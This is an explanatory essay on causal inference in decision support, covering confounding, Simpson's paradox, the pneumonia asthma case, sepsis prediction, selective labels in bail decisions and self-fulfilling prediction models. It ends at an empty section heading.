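# Causal AI and safe decision support: the difference between observing and intervening

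## Seeing an action and taking it are different questions

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation to use in choosing an action. That person, the operator, may be a plant controller, clinician, caseworker or dispatcher. Many such systems rely on a predictive model, which learns from past records to estimate how likely an outcome is, given what someone has observed about the case and under the practices in force when the records were made. But to choose an action, the operator needs an estimate of what will happen if she takes it. Methods that try to provide this estimate are usually called causal AI. A model that predicts outcomes accurately can still lead the operator to an action that makes them worse.

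### An invented plant

A hypothetical plant has a log of 1,000 shifts. The equipment ran hot on 500 of them and at normal temperature on the other 500. Hot equipment is more likely to trip, meaning it shuts itself down for protection and stops production. The operators know this, so they reduced load on 80% of the hot shifts and only 20% of the normal ones.

| | Load reduced | Load not reduced |
|---|---|---|
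| Hot shifts | 120 trips in 400 shifts (30%) | 50 trips in 100 shifts (50%) |
| Normal shifts | 5 trips in 100 shifts (5%) | 40 trips in 400 shifts (10%) |
| All shifts, as logged | 125 trips in 500 shifts (25%) | 90 trips in 500 shifts (18%) |
| If all 1,000 shifts had run this way | 175 trips (17.5%) | 300 trips (30%) |

Reducing load went with fewer trips on both hot and normal shifts. But the logged totals, which group shifts only by what the operators did, show trips on 25% of shifts with reduced load and 18% of the others. Someone who saw only these totals would advise against reducing load. The totals reverse the pattern because 400 of the 500 reduced-load shifts were hot, compared with 100 of the 500 others, so they mostly compare hot equipment with cool equipment. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

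The bottom row is the one relevant to the operator's question. Reducing load on every shift would give 175 trips, with 150 on the hot shifts and 25 on the normal ones. Never reducing it would give 300, with 250 on the hot shifts and 50 on the normal ones. The operators' mixed practice produced 215. If a system learned the 25-against-18 comparison and persuaded them to stop reducing load, there would be 85 more trips per 1,000 shifts.

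That row holds only if, among shifts at the same temperature, those with reduced load were otherwise just as likely to trip as the others. The log cannot show whether this is true. We can stipulate it for an invented plant, but an operator in a real one may have reduced load because of a noise that no sensor picked up.

A maintenance planner who knows only that last night's crew reduced load should put the chance of a trip at 25%, but it is a mistake to use that number to choose the load. A bigger log would not correct the error, since a million shifts under the same habits would show the same two percentages. Adding temperature to the model would correct it in this example, because temperature accounts for the whole distortion. In general, though, you can't tell from the log alone which variables a model needs.

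Medicine has real cases of the same gap. In a 2020 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Sema Sgaier, Vincent Huang and Charles Grace note that many observational studies linked vitamin D deficiency to higher risks of diabetes, hypertension, cardiovascular disease and cancer. Randomised trials then showed that vitamin D supplements do not reduce those risks. A low vitamin D level may still be a fair warning sign of these diseases, even though it was a poor guide to the effect of supplements.

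### Notation, graph and potential outcomes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that keeps the two questions apart. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, distinguishes the probability of an outcome given that we observed an action from its probability given that we intervened and set the action ourselves. In words, these are P(outcome given action) and P(outcome given do(action)). For the plant:

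- P(trip given load reduced) = 25%, but P(trip given do(load reduced)) = 17.5%.
- P(trip given load not reduced) = 18%, but P(trip given do(load not reduced)) = 30%.

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable by choice, regardless of what would normally determine it. Normally the heat of the equipment largely determines the load, so a reduced load in the log suggests that the equipment was hot and therefore more likely to trip. Under do(load reduced), the load comes down on hot and normal shifts alike, so a reduced load no longer indicates heat. Any remaining link between load and trips comes from the load's own effect on the equipment.

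Heat is the confounder in this story, a factor that influences both which action the operators take and what outcome follows. A causal graph puts the story into a diagram, with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The plant needs three arrows:

- heat → load
- heat → trip
- load → trip

An intervention on load removes the arrow from heat to load and leaves the other two in place. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defines an intervention as replacing the mechanism that sets a variable with a fixed value while keeping every other mechanism unchanged.

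The arrows missing from the graph matter as much as the ones drawn. Pearl discusses a graph of the same shape, in which a patient's sex affects both whether the patient takes a drug and whether the patient recovers, and observes that the missing arrows represent the assumptions. The most important assumption is that no other variable affects both drug use and recovery. Leaving out a fourth variable that affects both load and trip in the plant's graph, such as the unlogged noise, is a claim about the plant, and someone who knows the plant has to make it.

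Potential outcomes describe the same situation without a diagram. Each shift has two: what would happen with the load reduced, and what would happen with it not reduced. Both are defined before anyone acts, but the log can contain only one of them. The effect of an action is the difference between the expected outcomes with and without it, either for all cases or for cases of one kind. Reducing load lowers the trip rate by 12.5 percentage points over all shifts, by 20 points on hot shifts and by 5 on normal ones. In the raw log comparison, the trip rate was 7 points higher on shifts with reduced load.

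### Seeing, doing, imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). An operator at the invented plant might ask one question at each level.

| Level | The operator's question | Answer at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The log shows that last night's crew reduced load. How likely is it that the equipment tripped? | 25% |
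| Doing | If we reduce load on the next shift, whatever the temperature, how likely is a trip? | 17.5% |
| Imagining | The equipment ran hot, I left the load alone and it tripped. Would it have kept running if I had reduced load? | Somewhere between 40% and 100% likely |

The answer in the last row is vague because each shift runs only once, so no amount of data on trips and loads can show which shifts would have tripped at both loads. Suppose 50 of 100 hot shifts trip at full load, and 30 of the same 100 would have tripped at reduced load. If those 30 are all among the original 50, reducing load would have prevented 20 of the 50 trips, or 40%. But reducing load might instead have prevented all 50 and caused 30 new trips on other shifts, which would make the answer 100%. If an engineer could show that reducing load never causes a trip, the answer would be 40%.

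Even a perfect experiment leaves this range open. Pearl makes the same point about drug trials: nobody can rerun a trial on patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. He argues that a model good enough to answer questions about imagining can also be used to answer questions about doing and seeing, but the reverse does not hold. Elias Bareinboim and three co-workers later proved this mathematically for almost all causal models.

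Choosing an action is a question about doing, so most decision support belongs in the middle row. Incident reviews and lawsuits also involve imagining. In Pearl's example, civil courts ask whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) mentions philosophical scepticism about whether statements about interventions, or about counterfactuals, are meaningful at all. An operator deciding on a load can probably accept that doubt about interventions, but some of the scepticism about counterfactuals seems justified, given how wide the range above is.

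### Where the ideas came from

Potential outcomes began in agriculture. In a 1923 Polish paper, partly translated into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), the statistician Jerzy Neyman considered comparing several crop varieties on a field of many plots. He imagined one urn per variety, holding one ball per plot, with each ball showing the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the ball for the same plot from all the others, because each plot grows only one variety and what the others would have yielded there stays unknown.

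Neyman also faced the obstacle that left the imagining question unanswered at the plant. His formula for the error in comparing two varieties included the correlation between their yields on the same plot, which the experiment gave him no direct way to estimate. He advised assuming a perfect correlation and accepting that the error estimate might be too large.

Neyman used the idea for field experiments. The American statistician Donald Rubin extended it to data in which nobody had controlled who received which treatment, in work including Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Rubin (1972) had already concluded in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies* that researchers should randomise whenever possible, but that using carefully controlled nonrandomised data is reasonable and necessary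 in many cases. Researchers have argued since then about what careful control requires.

The diagrams have a separate origin. The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing path diagrams by 1921, and in 1960 the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention by deleting an equation from a model. Pearl combined these ideas in a 1995 paper. He objected that standard probability notation cannot distinguish observing a variable at some value from setting it to that value, which he wrote as "set" in this paper and "do" in later work. His opening example has the same structure as the plant example. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate against eelworms, and they choose by last year's infestation, so comparing fumigated with unfumigated plots is misleading however many plots there are. Pearl also showed how to derive a potential outcome from a causal model's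 equations, so the two traditions are largely different notations for the same subject. Potential outcomes are convenient for stating the question, and graphs for stating the assumptions.

In a comment published with the paper, the statisticians D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth praised the method but pointed out its weakness. Epidemiologists hesitate to call a risk factor a cause because they doubt they have observed all the common causes, and Cox and Wermuth thought them wise to hesitate. Epidemiologists still adopted the diagrams. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) recommended them as a starting point for working out which variables a study must measure and control.

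The note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* traces the three-level scheme to the first chapter of Judea Pearl's book *Causality* (2000). *The Book of Why* (2018), which Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie, made it popular as the "ladder of causation". Bareinboim and colleagues named it the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in his honour.

### What "causal AI" covers

For decision support, causal AI is best defined narrowly as any method that uses an explicit causal model, or explicit causal assumptions, to estimate the effects of actions. A modest regression can meet this definition, but a very large neural network that predicts trips from the plant's log does not. According to Pearl, refining the network's training objective will not change this as long as the objective refers only to the observed data.

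Researchers often use the term "causal AI" more broadly. Pearl's seven tools include methods for inferring parts of the causal graph from data and for handling missing records, and he considers understanding cause and effect necessary, though not sufficient, for human-level machine intelligence. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, in which a model learns to match known answers, at the level of seeing, and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results, at the level of doing.

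Advocates in public health and development use the term "causal AI" for both traditions. Sgaier, Huang and Grace include potential-outcome methods and causal graphs, and say that the algorithms that search large data sets make them AI. Their own project surveyed families in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and concluded that access to transport, not distance from a clinic, directly affected whether women gave birth in a health facility. The finding is interesting, but it came from survey data, and an intervention drawing on the results was still at the pilot stage when they wrote. They also present causal AI as a way to avoid the time and expense of trials, which fits poorly with their vitamin D example.

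Businesses use the term "causal ML" (causal machine learning) as often as "causal AI". MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Machine Learning Approach Answers What-If Questions* describes a method that predicts the outcome of a decision from data on past decisions, their outcomes and the confounders. Booking.com uses it to decide which customers should get a discount. The article calls the results "better guesses" and warns that testing for confounders can be impossible.

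The evidence behind the success stories varies in strength. Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which wanted to produce fewer faulty chips, tested its model with a controlled experiment. Managers changed the machine used for two production steps, kept the machines for the other steps the same, and found that the model had correctly identified the best one. The Swiss newspaper publisher Neue Zürcher Zeitung uses a model to recommend which articles to promote. Its editors gained confidence in the model because the recommendations usually matched their instincts, but they would also have matched if the model had merely learned the editors' habits.

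## How past decisions shape what a predictive model learns

The plant's log recorded what happened to equipment while operators were looking after it. Most of the data behind decision-support systems likewise record what happened while people were intervening. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, trace a clinical record to the course of the disease, clinicians' choice of treatment, and their choice of what to measure and when. A predictive model trained on the record learns a mixture of all three.

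The operator usually needs the baseline risk, the probability of the bad outcome if she does not take the action she is considering. At the plant, 170 of the 500 hot shifts had a trip, so a model that used only temperature would estimate a 34% risk on a hot shift. If operators leave the load alone, the risk is 50%. The model's estimate is lower because operators had reduced the load on most of the hot shifts.

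### Effective care makes dangerous cases look safe

Protection can even make the riskier group look safer in the data. Suppose operators had reduced the load on every hot shift, and this had cut the trip rate on those shifts to 2%. Normal shifts tripped 9% of the time, so hot equipment would have looked safer in the log. Researchers on a Pittsburgh-based pneumonia project encountered a similar reversal in the 1990s.

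The project aimed to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its main data set covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built models with eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. They trained the models on 9,847 patients, using 46 variables from the start of each stay, and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

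On that measure the neural network had no clear lead over logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) retell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* using a different measure, the AUC (also written AUROC). It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neural networks scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the project's data sets, and led by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. They were strong candidates for a clinical trial, but the team decided against using them because of a rule found by the less accurate rule learner.

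The rule learner produced rules that were easy to read. One rated patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Another rated pneumonia patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die than those without it.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the pneumonia patients with asthma in the data died less often than the rest. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care because doctors knew they were in danger, and the care was effective enough to more than offset the added risk. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so the models could link the good outcomes only to the asthma. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Both explanations draw on knowledge from outside the data set.

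A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent asthma patients home, withdrawing the care that had made them look low-risk. The team noticed the rule in time, so nobody was harmed. They reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried that a neural network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially good care and so looked safe. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that they could set to zero or reverse.

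Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who developed the rule learner, had already described the general problem in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their data contained only hospital patients, so any model built from them relies on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. One version of their rules classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those died, a rate of 1%, which was roughly the standard the project's clinicians had asked for. But all 1,521 were in hospital, so the test did not show that they would have been safe at home. The team planned a further check on a study that included outpatients.

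### Clinicians' suspicion becomes an input

The pneumonia records also reflected doctors' judgments. Caruana and colleagues' own model assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. They suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The database coded normal and missing results alike, which makes the evidence less clear, but a model can learn about a doctor's impression from the tests she orders. The "admission" findings were also the most abnormal values from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may have been recorded after the decision they were supposed to inform.

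Timing matters even more for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used warning systems in American hospitals. Its first version produces a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

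Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well the model performed without such help. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and treated it as a sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis. They then evaluated the model at three cut-offs. "Flagged" means a score of 6 or more, at which the hospital sends an alert.

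| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged stays that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the first of those orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row is not evidence of early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis. Researchers typically use the middle row's cut-off. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, so the middle row still counts detections of cases that clinicians had probably already spotted. In the bottom row, the model does no better than chance, since a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the study.

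Excluding the scores that came after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most. Kamran and colleagues found that it fell to 0.53 when they excluded only those scores, compared with 0.61 when they excluded only the scores that came after an order for fluids.

Only part of the fall should be attributed to the model copying clinicians. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because there is less data. The typical sepsis patient had 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough guide, 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop might have happened even if the model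 had not copied clinicians.

The scoring method may explain some of the rest. It used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while other patients could be scored for days, which gave them more chances of a high score.

Results at other hospitals vary widely, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of sepsis patients while sending alerts on 18% of all patients. Epic replied, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations with different workflows had published evidence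 of benefits to patients. That could be true even if the Michigan figures are right, because an AUROC does not measure what happens to patients when a hospital uses the alerts.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, along with many false alarms. These AUROCs are much better, but they are weak evidence that the model warns early unless they exclude scores calculated after clinicians had acted. The new version still uses medications and procedures as inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

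The second version also learns to predict sepsis as defined by the international standard Sepsis-3, and patients meet that definition late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 perfectly, but only 6 hours ahead, would usually be too late for them.

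### Outcomes that exist only for some actions

The pneumonia and sepsis records had an outcome for every patient, but court records often lack one for some defendants. When an American judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, she may see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use such tools. But a defendant in jail can't miss court, so the records show who misses court only among released defendants. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this problem, "selective labels".

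In a hypothetical court, 1,000 defendants have files that look identical. Judges release 600 of them, and 60 of those (10%) miss their court date. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a 10% risk for everyone with such a file. But the judges also saw things that were not in the files. One defendant's sister promised at the hearing to drive him to court, and another defendant gave evasive answers. If the judges used these clues well, the 400 people they detained were riskier than the 600 they released. If they acted on a prejudice unrelated to reliability, 10% may be about right for everyone.

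The files don't show which it was. If the court had released all 1,000 people, between 60 and 460 of them might have missed their court date, so the true risk for the group is between 6% and 46%.

An analyst can make the problem of missing outcomes worse by recording detained defendants as people who did not miss court. Whatever led judges to detain them would then look like a sign of low risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia data. The pneumonia data also had a selection problem, because patients whom doctors sent home in 1987 and 1988 never entered the database. Lenders similarly can't observe whether the applicants they turned down would have defaulted.

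Raji and colleagues note that developers claim 65–70% accuracy in predicting reoffending but have not disclosed their evaluation data. Such accuracy can be measured only for people who were free to reoffend. A court that wants to detain fewer people needs to know about those it now detains, whom the figure does not cover.

A model trained on old records can also overestimate today's risk if organisations have since adopted measures that reduce it. Raji and colleagues warn of these "zombie predictions". For instance, if a court began sending defendants reminders of their court dates last year, and the reminders helped, a model trained on earlier cases would overestimate the risk that today's defendants will fail to appear.

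### Markers mistaken for causes

The problems described so far came from actions that changed, revealed or hid the outcome. Problems can also arise when an input is a marker, something that accompanies the outcome without producing it. Vitamin D is an example, tested in the trials described earlier.

Caruana and colleagues' second model could lead to the same mistake. They trained it on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 variables each, to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. Hospitals with unusually high readmission rates pay a financial penalty, so a manager has good reason to look through the model for something the hospital could change.

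One patient in the paper has a predicted risk of readmission of 93%. The six inputs that add most to it are all drugs from the last stay, including chemotherapy, steroids and ondansetron, which treats the nausea that chemotherapy causes. If the hospital stopped giving ondansetron, the predicted risk would go down, but the patient would still have cancer and would also feel sick. Cancer is the confounder because it leads doctors to prescribe the drug and also leads to readmission.

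Outpatient visits are harder to interpret. Patients with 100 to 200 such visits in the past year had a lower predicted risk, and many of them were dialysis patients who came in once or twice a week. Caruana and colleagues think the risk is lower because these patients get regular outpatient care. If so, more appointments might help other patients too. But perhaps patients who can keep up such a schedule are more stable to begin with, in which case extra appointments would do little.

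Caruana and colleagues say that the model is not causal and that human experts must work out the reasons behind its predictions. They did not test what happens when a hospital changes these inputs. Medical common sense is probably enough to predict the effect for ondansetron, but it isn't for outpatient visits.

### Why accuracy on held-out records does not help

Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they set aside at random before training. These come from the same hospitals, courts or shifts as the training records, where the same people made decisions in the same way. The asthma patients among the 4,352 test cases had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. The asthma rule would therefore have made test predictions more accurate, and correcting it would probably have lowered the score. Adding hospitals would not have exposed the problem if they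 all treated asthma patients alike, and these data already came from 78 hospitals.

In the plant example, a test on held-out shifts can't show whether heat influences load or load influences heat. If we reverse the arrow from heat to load in the plant's causal graph and keep the other two arrows, the new graph can match every number in the log, and its predictions on held-out shifts will be just as accurate. But the new graph has no confounder, so it implies that the raw comparison gives the effect of the action.

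| | True graph (heat → load) | Reversed graph (load → heat) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the log | Exact | Exact |
| Trip rate if operators always reduce load | 17.5% | 25% |
| Trip rate if they never do | 30% | 18% |
| Advice | Reduce load | Leave it alone |

The two graphs imply opposite decisions, and no test on logged shifts can show which graph is right. An engineer can tell because she knows that operators read the temperature before they set the load. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about one of their methods, which searches for graphs that fit the data. Different graphs may fit equally well, and these are interchangeable for predicting deaths but not for predicting the effects of treatments.

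A different kind of test can expose some of these problems. Kamran and colleagues needed to know only when clinicians placed each order, and didn't need new patients. The pneumonia project needed outcomes for patients treated at home, and a court would need outcomes for the kinds of defendants it now detains.

### Readable models help, but only so far

A readable rule exposed the asthma problem, which may be a reason to make every model readable. Caruana and colleagues argue for this in medicine, and the results from their own type of model support them. The model adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk, each from one variable or a pair of variables, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. This readability did not reduce accuracy on the pneumonia data, where the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests,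 a standard method that is much harder to read.

The model learned the asthma pattern again, where people could see it. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed both patterns. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that the team's readable model, a rule learner, had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. He believes the neural network had learned those patterns without anyone knowing at the time, so the team had been right to worry about what else it contained.

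Readers caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. They would probably have missed a misleading rule that sounded plausible. Even a strange-looking pattern can be impossible to interpret from the graph. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be a chance pattern in the data. If doctors are giving the oldest patients less care, a hospital could save lives by changing that, but the graph would look the same either way.

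Prosperi, Guo and colleagues (2020) write in *Causal inference and counterfactual prediction in machine learning for actionable healthcare* that a predictive model's parameters and predictions do not necessarily have a causal meaning. A readable model lets people see its parameters, but they still need other evidence to interpret them. Readability also gets harder to use as models grow. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and the paper presenting it shows the top six for each of three patients.

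Repairing a bad rule is also harder than finding it. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining may not remove the pattern, because the data still contain wheezing and a count of how many of ten diseases, including asthma, each patient has. Setting the asthma term to zero in the finished model treats asthma as harmless, although Caruana and colleagues say that these patients are at much higher risk outside hospital. A doctor can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but she has to decide by how much without any data on asthma patients treated at home.

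## What happens once people act on the predictions

The plant, court and hospital records described so far mostly reflect decisions people made without a model. Once people use a model, its predictions influence their decisions, which change the outcomes that developers later use to check it. Deploying a predictive model is therefore an intervention. After deployment, a model can look more accurate because of the harm it does or less accurate because of the good it does.

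### A model that costs lives and gains accuracy

This invented example is based on one in van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to ease their condition rather than cure it. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

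| | Predicted survival | Survivors if treated | Survivors if untreated | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 | 60 (treated) |
| 100 patients with fast tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 | 20 (untreated) |

The predictions are exactly right under the old practice of treating everyone. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, those with slow tumours. But radiotherapy does not improve their survival, while it doubles survival among patients with fast tumours. The new rule withdraws treatment from the only patients who benefit from it, so 80 people survive instead of 100.

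The centre then checks the model's AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting a tie as half. Under the old practice, 60% of the survivors had slow tumours and 60% of those who died had fast ones. The model ranked the survivor higher in 36% of pairs and tied in 48%, for an AUC of 0.60. Under the new rule, 75% of the survivors have slow tumours and 67% of those who die have fast ones, and the AUC rises to about 0.71. It rises because the 20 extra deaths all occur among patients the model already ranked lower.

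### When a rise in accuracy signals harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new decision rule than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. The radiotherapy model is both harmful and self-fulfilling by these definitions.

The analysis of when this happens assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. It also assumes that doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now treat only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for only one group. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes become more different and falls if they become more similar, so anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can tell from the change in AUC whether the new treatment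 policy helped.

| Earlier practice | New rule | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a poor outlook | Poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a poor outlook | Good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
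| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Good outlook | Benefit | Harm |

The top row is the radiotherapy case. If the treatment helps patients with a poor outlook at all, a centre that makes this change is certain to harm them and to raise the model's AUC. This is true however accurate the model was on the old records, so testing it at more hospitals beforehand would not prevent the harm.

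A treatment doesn't need an unusually large effect to produce such a case. In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 combinations of group size, outlook and treatment effect, with odds ratios for the treatment between 1/2.5 and 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even among treatments that were beneficial on average, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

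Some clinicians ration treatment by predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite small cell lung cancer, where clinicians use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they believe more treatment would be futile. If they are right, this spares patients a burden. But a low predicted survival doesn't show that treatment would be futile, because a patient with a poor outlook may still gain a lot from it.

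*Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*, an article in the trade publication pharmaphorum, quotes a similar hypothetical example from Ewen Harrison, a medical informatics specialist at the University of Edinburgh. A hospital builds a tool to find knee-replacement patients who will recover poorly and need intensive rehabilitation. But rehabilitation is scarce, so the hospital reverses the tool's purpose and uses the same model to give rehabilitation to the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as predicted.

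### Good calibration before and after

The radiotherapy centre would have learned more by checking calibration, which means checking whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival actually survive. The model still predicts 40% for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but a successful new treatment that raised their survival to 60% would have produced an equally large mismatch in the other direction.

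Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a stronger result: if a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. For each group of patients,

change in survival = (new treatment rate − old treatment rate) × effect of treatment on survival.

If the same prediction is correct both before and after people act on it, the group's survival has not changed, so one of the two factors must be zero. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or the change in treatment made no difference to survival. The paper concludes that such a model is "not useful" for treatment decisions.

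That conclusion is too strong when a treatment has harms the model does not predict. Suppose the centre had used the same predictions the other way round, treating the patients with fast tumours and sparing those with slow ones. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have been perfectly calibrated before and after. But the centre would have achieved its aim, because 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival.

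The theorem also relies on the model having only one yes-or-no feature. A model with more features may give the same score to different kinds of patients, and then gains for some can cancel out losses for others. The model would still look well calibrated and the average outcome would be unchanged, even though some patients had been harmed.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful warning has the opposite problem. In another version of the invented plant, operators have never reduced load, and 250 of 500 hot shifts end in a trip, as do 50 of 500 normal shifts. The plant installs an alarm that sounds on every hot shift. Operators begin to reduce load whenever they hear it, which lowers the trip rate on hot shifts from 50% to 30%.

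| | Alarm installed, nobody acts on it | Operators reduce load at every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trips in 1,000 shifts | 300 | 200 |
| Alarms followed by a trip | 50% | 30% |
| Trips that an alarm preceded | 83% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The alarm sounds on the same shifts in both columns. It prevents 100 trips, but every measure of its accuracy gets worse. A manager who reviews the second column will count 350 alarms that appear false. If reducing load never causes a trip, 100 of those were correct warnings that the operators acted on in time.

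Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show the same effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model based on health records. They relabelled some patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated as treated, then removed the bad outcome for a share of those who had had it, as though the treatment had worked. The measured AUC dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model stayed the same. They warn that a hospital might respond by updating or abandoning a model that is helping its patients.

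The proposed correction adds the prevented outcomes back in. At the plant, operators now reduce load on half of all shifts, which lowers the risk of a trip on those shifts by 20 percentage points, so the alarm has prevented trips on 10% of all shifts. Alarms sound on half of all shifts, so the prevented trips correspond to 10%/0.5, or 20%, of alarms. Adding these to the 30% of alarms that are still followed by a trip gives 50%, which matches the left-hand column. The method also recovers the 83%.

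In Ansari and colleagues' own simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method requires the 20-point effect of reducing load, which the predictive model does not supply. Someone has to estimate that effect separately, assuming that no unmeasured confounder distorts the estimate, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested. They also assume that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts, which would be false if a clinician saw a low score and decided against treatment.

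Giving the model the treatment as an extra input is simpler, but Ansari and colleagues think it can make matters worse. Clinicians treat the patients they are most worried about, so a predictive model often learns to associate treatment with higher risk, just as reduced load was associated with more trips in the plant's original log.

### Retraining on the results

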